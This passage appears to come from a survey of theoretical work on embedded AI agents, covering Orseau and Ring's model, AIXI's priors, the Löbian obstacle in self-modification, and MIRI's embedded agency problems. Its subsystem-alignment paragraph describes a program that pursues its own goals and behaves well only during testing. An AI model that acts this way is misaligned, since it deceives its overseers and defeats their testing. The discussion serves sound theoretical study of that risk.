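
Since no human knows the true environment for certain, Orseau and Ring suggest starting from a universal prior for $\rho$ and biasing it with all the knowledge that seems relevant. They also accept an accurate model of the real world that isn't universal, although they consider this less realistic. With either approach, the designers would still need a way to turn their knowledge of physics and engineering into probabilities for the bits of a memory block.

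Soares's main complaint, in *Formalizing Two Problems of Realistic World-Models* (2015), is that the framework needs a $\rho$ that already captures our beliefs about the environment. He credits Orseau and Ring with describing the problem that humans face when they build an embedded agent, but he thinks their description helps little with naturalized induction, where the whole difficulty is how to arrive at such beliefs from inside the world. Hibbard calls the framework elegant and says that its few assumptions let it express any way of embedding an agent. But he concludes that the lack of assumptions also keeps it from being the basis of a solution, because it assumes nothing about what the agent observes and so has no formula for computing $\rho$ from observations.

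Leuenberger fills the gap with a universal prior over sequences of mind-states, which he updates on a single fact, the agent's present state. He argues that this is enough because that state already includes everything the agent knows. The agent doesn't know where in the sequence it is, so he also puts a simplicity prior on its position. This gives a definite $\rho$, though he says computing it efficiently would require a new line of research.

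Leuenberger's $\rho$ also raises a difficulty for designers comparing programs. In the two-bit example, the probability of anvils was the same whichever bits the designers chose. In his formula, the state is evidence about the world that produced it, so the probability of anvils could be higher for a block with a guard than for one without, perhaps because guards mostly turn up in worlds where something falls on unguarded cores. It isn't obvious that designers should treat their own choice as evidence about the world.

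AIXI has a milder form of the same problem. Its prior depends on the choice of a universal Turing machine, since a program that is short on one machine can be long on another. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, proved that a bad choice can make the agent perform very badly. For any computable policy, such as never leaving one corner of a room, they construct a prior that gives nearly all its weight to a world that looks normal while the agent follows the policy but gives zero reward forever after the first deviation. The agent stays in the corner, so it never gets evidence against this belief. It will leave only if it expects almost no reward from staying.

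Leike and Hutter call this a dogmatic prior. An AIXI with a dogmatic prior can come arbitrarily close to the lowest possible intelligence score when measured with an ordinary prior. For any chosen margin, there is also a machine on which "do nothing" scores within that margin of the maximum. They conclude that AIXI is a relative theory of intelligence, because its optimality depends on the machine.

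No one has a good test for excluding such machines as unnatural, though Leike and Hutter do consider theirs unnatural. The machine behind a dogmatic prior can run every ordinary program with only about ten extra bits, if the agent is to keep obeying until its expected reward falls below 0.001. One could require short translations in both directions between an acceptable machine and a reference machine, but someone would still have to choose the reference machine.

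Needing a prior does not by itself count against Orseau and Ring's model in a comparison with AIXI, which needs one too. The models differ in how much the designers have to supply and when it matters. For AIXI, they have to choose a universal Turing machine, and everything else follows from the definition. AIXI also keeps learning, and its predictions about the results of the actions it takes converge to the truth, even if it never finds out what other actions would have led to. In Orseau and Ring's model, $\rho$ determines the choice of program once, before the first step. If $\rho$ is wrong, the agent recovers only if the chosen program happens to be able to learn.

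### What the model leaves out about learning

The distribution $\rho$ contains a kind of learning, but this happens in the designers' equation. Suppose they give the two worlds equal probability and leave the core without a guard. If the core survives the first step, the probability of world A falls from 1/2 to 1/3, because survival was certain in B but had only an even chance in A. After three steps it is 1/9. The conditional probabilities in $\rho$ reflect these changes, but the block has learned nothing and still holds the same two bits as at the start.

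A third bit can change that if it works as a sensor. The core starts unguarded, and if the first step shows that anvils are falling, the sensor switches on a guard. In world A, the core has a 1/2 chance of surviving the first step and is guarded from then on, so it is worth $\frac12\left(\frac12 + \frac12\cdot\frac{13}{15}\right) = \frac{7}{15}$. In world B, it never gets a guard and is worth 1. At even odds, the three-bit program averages 11/15, compared with 2/3 for the bare core and 3/5 for the guarded one. It remains the best of the three until the probability of world A reaches 5/8. Above that, a guard from the start is better.

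The definition therefore rewards a program for learning whenever learning improves its results, and it accounts for the risk the program faces while it learns. The Legg-Hutter measure cannot do this for dangers to the agent's own computation. The model does not explain how a good learner in this position works. In the example, the sensor reports which world the program is in, but a real program would have to infer this from ambiguous changes to its own bits, some of which might be damage.

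Soares lists three things a theory of such learning would need. The first is a set of possible worlds for the program to learn about, but most computable worlds don't contain the program, and nobody has a satisfactory definition of what it means for a world to contain a program. The second is a way to score the learning, including whether a program should get credit for building a new sensor or for changing the world to make it easier to predict. The third is a prior over the possible worlds. Orseau and Ring use the designers' utility function and $\rho$ in place of answers to all three.

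Even so, their model can represent problems that AIXI's framework can't, including one from Soares. In his Heating Up game, an agent faces a box of ten prizes. It can take one prize, or it can try to crack the box and take all ten, which requires a very long computation. A thermometer destroys the prizes if the agent's processor gets too hot. The outcome depends on how the agent computes as well as on what it does, and Soares points out that no environment in the Legg-Hutter measure captures this. In Orseau and Ring's model, the environment runs the agent's code, so heat is one of the code's effects on its surroundings. The model can rank a program that cracks the box slowly and keeps the processor cool above one that overheats it, if $\rho$ describes the thermometer and the processor correctly.

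Hibbard proposes an alternative agent that learns a model of both itself and its environment. An agent with limited resources can't calculate what it would do with a better computer, because that calculation would require the better computer. Hibbard's agent therefore learns from its own history to predict the value of its actions, including actions that protect or extend its hardware. Unlike Orseau and Ring, Hibbard specifies how to compute each quantity, but he has to bring back separate actions and observations, which their final equation had eliminated.

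Lewandowski and colleagues make a related criticism, that the work on universal AI, including the embedded version, did not consider learning under limited capacity. This is slightly unfair to Orseau and Ring, who limit the initial program to $\tilde{l}$ bits and let the world limit its computation, though they don't study how an agent should learn within those limits. Lewandowski and colleagues do, by giving the agent an objective they call interactivity, which favours future behaviour that is complex but predictable from past experience. An agent with this objective does worse if it ever stops learning, however large it is. In their experiments, deep nonlinear neural networks had trouble sustaining interactivity, while deep linear ones sustained more of it as they grew. The need to keep learning depends largely on the objective, since an agent whose only goal is to keep its core intact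 might do best to find somewhere safe and learn nothing more.

### Is the model too general?

Wyeth and Hutter grant that the model seems to capture every problem of embeddedness, but it makes so few assumptions that they are "not convinced that it is a useful theory of intelligence". The two-bit example supports their doubt. The designers can make either starting block the best one by changing $p$. Without further restrictions on $\rho$, they could do the same for any program by describing a world that rewards only that program, so the definition doesn't rule anything out.

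Orseau had heard similar complaints by 2013. He defended the framework's generality as a feature of the real world. He told MIRI that people who found the framework too difficult should "blame the real world", because he and Ring had wanted one closer to the real world rather than one in which theorems are easy to prove and algorithms easy to write.

This is a fair reply to anyone who says that the model describes the wrong problem. It is less effective against Wyeth and Hutter, who object that we learn too little from the model about the problem it describes. The real world has particular laws, and a more specific theory could use them to work out which programs survive. The 2012 paper proves no theorem about its final equation. The more specific results, about delusion boxes and forged memories, come from the companion papers, which make stronger assumptions about what the environment can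 do to the agent.

Orseau and Ring concede that their framework may be a step backward from Russell's bounded optimality for narrow AI, meaning systems built for one kind of task. It hides the loop of actions and observations inside the world, which makes the agent's behavior harder to reason about. They think the tradeoff is worthwhile for general AI, because an agent that its environment can alter is mortal, and Russell's definition leaves this out. Orseau's estimate of the framework's practical value in 2013 was modest. He thought there were still interesting things to do with it, and that it was at least useful for reminding people that the real world differs from textbook simplifications.

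## How did MIRI use the model, and what did its work on embedded agency add?

Orseau and Ring say their definition avoids self-reference because it scores whole programs from outside the world. The designers do the reasoning, and the program they choose need not prove anything about itself. An AI that rewrites its own code loses this advantage because it must do the designers' reasoning from inside the world.

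### An agent that chooses its successor

Fallenstein and Soares argue that Orseau and Ring's final equation also describes the goal of a self-improving AI choosing its next version. AIXI's formula is based on the assumption that AIXI will keep maximising in later cycles. In Orseau and Ring's 2012 framework, an agent's future versions are part of the environment, so the agent needs some reason to think they will behave well.

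Fallenstein and Soares reduce the problem to one choice. The agent makes an observation $o$ and takes an action $a$, which includes the state it leaves itself in. Moving a robot arm and rewriting its own code are therefore the same kind of choice. A function $EU(o,a)$ gives the expected utility of each action. The agent has a definition of this function but may be unable to calculate its values.

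The agent also has a fallback action for every observation, such as doing nothing, and an untrusted component called the suggester, which looks for a better action. The suggester must supply a formal proof that its action has at least as much expected utility as the fallback. The agent takes the suggested action if the proof is valid and the fallback otherwise. As long as the proof system proves only true statements, the agent never chooses an action with lower expected utility than the fallback.

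Suppose the suggester proposes a small rewrite that keeps this architecture. The model includes a probability and a utility for the boundary between agent and environment breaking down before the next step, which could cover damage from an anvil. If the boundary holds, the agent has to prove that its successor will do at least as well as the successor's own fallback. The natural argument is that the successor will either use the fallback or act on a valid proof that another action is at least as good, but this requires the agent to infer that whatever the successor proves is true.

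If $T$ is the agent's proof system and $T'$ the successor's, then $T$ needs to prove, for the relevant statements $\varphi$,

$$\Box_{T'}\,\varphi \to \varphi$$

where $\Box_{T'}\,\varphi$ means that $T'$ proves $\varphi$. If the two systems are the same, this is a disaster. Löb's theorem, a 1955 result in logic, implies that a system that proves "if I can prove $\varphi$, then $\varphi$ is true" already proves $\varphi$ itself. The agent could then prove that every action is at least as good as the fallback, however harmful the action is.

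If the agent instead uses a standard system such as ZFC, the usual axioms of set theory, it cannot make the inference, so it cannot use this argument to justify even an obviously safe rewrite that keeps the same proof system. Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff called this problem the Löbian obstacle in 2013.

An agent that trusts its future versions too much runs into the procrastination paradox. Suppose it wants someone to press a button and does not care when. It can press the button now, or wait and face the same choice later with the same code. It reasons that its next version will either press the button or have a proof that the button will be pressed, so waiting is fine. Every later version reasons the same way, and the button is never pressed. An agent that uses ZFC can't prove that waiting is safe, so it presses the button immediately. Any solution to the Löbian obstacle therefore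 has to avoid bringing the paradox back.

One partial solution uses a sequence of proof systems. The lowest, $T_0$, is ZFC, and each higher system has extra axioms that let an agent using it trust the system below. An agent that starts with $T_7$ can build a successor that uses $T_6$, and so on. After seven rewrites, the agent uses $T_0$ and can't justify another rewrite in this way.

Fallenstein instead found an ascending sequence of systems. Each system trusts the next one, but only about statements that a computer could check separately for each moment, such as "up to time $t$, the AI has not destroyed the world". This allows an unlimited series of rewrites. "Someone will eventually press the button" is not such a statement, because no finite wait could refute it.

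Orseau and Ring's discount weights have a finite sum, which sets a known limit at any moment on how much utility a plan can still add. The agent can therefore replace a comparison of two infinite futures with an infinite list of finite checks, provided that the utilities and weights are computable rational numbers.

Fallenstein and Soares acknowledge that real agents cannot prove theorems about the physical world, but they expect formal proofs to be more useful for reasoning about source code. The paradox doesn't seem to depend on proofs, though, because a system by Paul Christiano and colleagues that used probabilities instead had almost the same problem. So it is reasonable to read the paradox as a warning about self-trust in general, although the Löbian obstacle in its exact form applies only to agents that require proofs.

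### When thinking has side effects

Soares asked what a complete statement of the embedded agent's problem would look like. He wanted a counterpart to the Legg-Hutter measure for agents inside their worlds, and he used the Heating Up game to show why the original measure is inadequate for them.

In that game, the agent gets a reward of 1 for a single prize, 10 for cracking the box and 0 for overheating. To crack the box, it has to reverse a hash, which is easy to compute but takes a very long time to undo.

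Suppose two agents crack the box, one slowly on a cool processor and the other quickly on a hot one. The first gets 10 in the game and the second gets 0, but a Legg-Hutter environment has to reward them equally because their actions are the same.

Orseau and Ring's model can distinguish them, and it can also assign a value to speed. As a constructed example, suppose the utility at each step is one tenth of the number of prizes the agent holds, and each step weighs 99% as much as the one before, with weights that add up to 1. A program that takes one prize at once is worth 0.1. A program that needs $n$ steps to crack the box without overheating is worth $0.99^n$, the share of the total weight remaining when it finishes. Cracking the box is better if it takes at most 229 steps, so the designers should look for a program that works as fast as the thermometer allows, and settle for one prize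 if that is still too slow.

Soares also asks what it means for a deterministic agent in a deterministic world to be one that "could have" done something else. Orseau and Ring's designers can avoid this question by comparing the results of putting different bits in the block. The agent has no such alternatives to compare, because its program will produce only one action.

Soares's last problem concerns goals such as making diamond, which he defines as carbon atoms bonded to four other carbon atoms. A reward based on a camera image would favour an agent that puts a photograph of diamonds in front of the camera. The 2012 model can avoid this by letting the utility function score a description of the whole world. But someone still has to find the carbon atoms in that description, which might be written in terms of quantum fields. Soares calls this problem ontology identification, and the model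 does not help solve it.

### The four problems of embedded agency

*Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) organises MIRI's questions into four problems: decision theory, embedded world-models, robust delegation and subsystem alignment. The part on world-models cites Orseau and Ring, but mainly to object that their 2012 definition relies on "a sort of super-intelligent designer" who thinks about reality from outside. Demski and Garrabrant describe their list as largely a reworking of an earlier MIRI agenda. Fallenstein and Soares's paper adapts the model's equations, so it shows the model's influence much more clearly than *Embedded Agency* does.

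Decision theory is about how to compare actions when the agent's choice is itself a fact about the world. Demski and Garrabrant illustrate the difficulty with an agent that can take \$5 or \$10. It searches for a proof that taking the \$5 leads to more money. If it finds one, it takes the \$5, and otherwise it takes the \$10.

The agent would take the \$5 if it could prove the statement "if I take the \$5 I get \$5, and if I take the \$10 I get nothing". The first half of the statement would then be true, and so would the second, since in logic an "if" statement with a false condition counts as true. A proof of the statement would thus make it true, so by Löb's theorem the statement is provable. Given enough time, the agent finds the proof and takes the \$5.

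Orseau and Ring's equation ranks this program below one that takes the \$10, so it gives the designers the right answer, but it does not specify how an agent that knows its own code should reason about actions it won't take.

Embedded world-models have to fit inside an agent that is much smaller than the world. Orseau and Ring's model expresses this constraint by limiting the initial program to $\tilde{l}$ bits. But it doesn't specify what such an agent should believe, and the usual theory is inadequate here. Bayesian learning works well if the true world is among the agent's hypotheses, but otherwise the agent's beliefs may swing back and forth forever. Ordinary probability theory also assumes that a reasoner knows all the consequences of its beliefs, whereas even an agent that knew the exact laws of physics could work out only a few of their consequences.

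Robust delegation covers the Löbian obstacle and the wider problem of building a more capable successor that keeps the original goals. The model suits this problem well because the designers choose the first of a series of programs and judge it by everything that follows. It also assumes that they can write down exactly what they want. Demski and Garrabrant emphasise Goodhart's law, which says that a measure tends to stop tracking its target once someone optimises for it. For example, a basketball coach who picks players only by height will get a worse team than the usual link between height and skill suggests.

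The $\arg\max$ in Orseau and Ring's definition optimises as hard as possible, so it is especially vulnerable to mistakes in the utility function. Demski and Garrabrant discuss quantilization, a milder rule that picks at random from, say, the best 1% of a trusted range of options. If the average error over the whole range is $c$, the designers will overestimate the chosen option by at most $100c$ on average, a guarantee the $\arg\max$ lacks.

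Subsystem alignment is about conflict inside an agent. A search through a large space of programs may find one that pursues its own goals and behaves well only during testing. With a correct $\rho$ and $u$, Orseau and Ring's equation gives that program a lower value because it takes the later bad behaviour into account. But nobody can calculate the maximum the equation requires, and testing is a poor substitute. If designers wanted a program that prints only 1s, for example, verifying a random program by watching it would in the worst case take a time that grows faster than any computable function of the program's length. The model can represent a program that behaves well only during testing, but it treats the block of bits as a single unit and cannot describe conflict among its parts.

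### Embedding AIXI itself

Other researchers kept AIXI's prior and tried to include the agent in its own hypotheses. Adding worlds with a second AIXI to the list of hypotheses doesn't help, because an agent that reasons with the longer list is a new agent, and the list may not include worlds that contain that agent.

Fallenstein, Jessica Taylor and Christiano found a way around this in 2015 with reflective oracles. An oracle is an imaginary device that answers questions no ordinary program can. A reflective oracle answers questions of the form "does this machine output 1 with a probability above $q$?", even about machines that consult the same oracle. Suppose a machine queries the oracle about whether it is more likely to output 1 than 0, then outputs 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if it is no. Either fixed answer would be wrong, so the oracle answers yes or no with equal probability. The machine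 then outputs 1 exactly half the time, and neither answer is false.

With a reflective oracle, a version of AIXI can consider worlds that contain agents as powerful as itself. In *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (2016), Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein proved that a program can approximate at least one reflective oracle by making a series of guesses that converge on the right answers. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025) extends this result from machines that output only 0s and 1s to machines with larger alphabets.

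Wyeth and Hutter call reflective AIXI "an excellent (and perhaps underappreciated) approach to embeddedness". Unlike Orseau and Ring's model, it comes with a prior and learns from its own percepts. But it needs unlimited computing power and still acts on its environment from outside, through separate actions and percepts, so although it can model other agents like itself, it can't model a blow that corrupts its own processor.

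Wyeth and Hutter also analysed a more direct approach, joint AIXI, which uses one universal distribution to predict both the agent's actions and its percepts. The agent's own actions then become evidence about the world. For example, if two hypotheses agree about every percept but give the agent's last action probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, joint AIXI multiplies the odds in favour of the first by nine, while ordinary AIXI leaves them unchanged.

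Joint AIXI's distribution can predict badly even in a trivial environment that returns each action as the next percept. Wyeth and Hutter proved that for some sequence of actions, the probability it assigns to the correct percepts shrinks to zero. The sequence is uncomputable, and they treat it as the choice of an adversary. They do not know whether joint AIXI would ever produce such actions itself, so the theorem does not prove that the agent fails in practice.

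The probabilities that the universal distribution assigns to the next symbol can add up to less than 1. Normalisation rescales them to add up to exactly 1, and the rescaled distribution learns to predict any deterministic computable environment, whatever actions the agent takes, as long as the percepts never stop. Wyeth and Hutter doubt that this extends to random environments, but the question is open. Normalisation also has a drawback for the anvil problem, because it removes the missing probability that Martin and colleagues interpreted as the agent's chance of dying.

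*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, a November 2025 paper co-written by Hutter, uses a single prior over "universes" that produce both the agent's actions and its percepts. It replaces the reflective oracle with a reflective universal inductor, a predictor that can reason about universes whose inhabitants use the same predictor. The prior gives more weight to simpler universes, and a universe is simpler if its agents share code, so an agent's own choice is evidence about what similar agents will do.

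This can make cooperation rational in the prisoner's dilemma. Suppose two players get 3 each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect, while a lone defector gets 5 and a lone cooperator 0. If the agent thinks the other player will match its choice with probability $p$, cooperating is worth $3p$ and defecting is worth $p + 5(1-p)$. Cooperation is better when $p$ is above 5/7.

Dogmatic priors can trap these agents too, since an agent may take any departure from its usual behaviour as a sign that it lives in a bad universe. The theory also requires all the agents to share an oracle or inductor. Its formal goals exclude policies that the agent or the environment modifies, and it leaves safe self-modification to future work, with a citation to Orseau and Ring. Unlike their model, it includes a theory of learning and of other agents, but it lacks the rewritable memory block.

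Lewandowski and colleagues, writing in December 2025, stay closer to the 2012 model. As in that model, the environment runs the agent. They also use the environment as the reference machine for measuring complexity, which removes AIXI's arbitrary choice of a universal Turing machine. But they study a single objective, whereas Orseau and Ring allow any utility function.

The more recent *Artificial Agency Program* (2026) includes separate limits on sensing, acting and computing in its equations for an embedded agent, which can spend part of its effort on changing them. This is more practical than describing the agent only as a sequence of memory states, because engineers can measure a sensor's bandwidth or a computing budget. But it brings back the separation that Orseau and Ring removed. In its basic equations, the outside world affects the agent's memory only through observations, and the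 agent's internal operations do not directly affect the outside world. An anvil could therefore affect the agent's memory only through an observation, and the equations would need an extra term for the heat in Soares's game.
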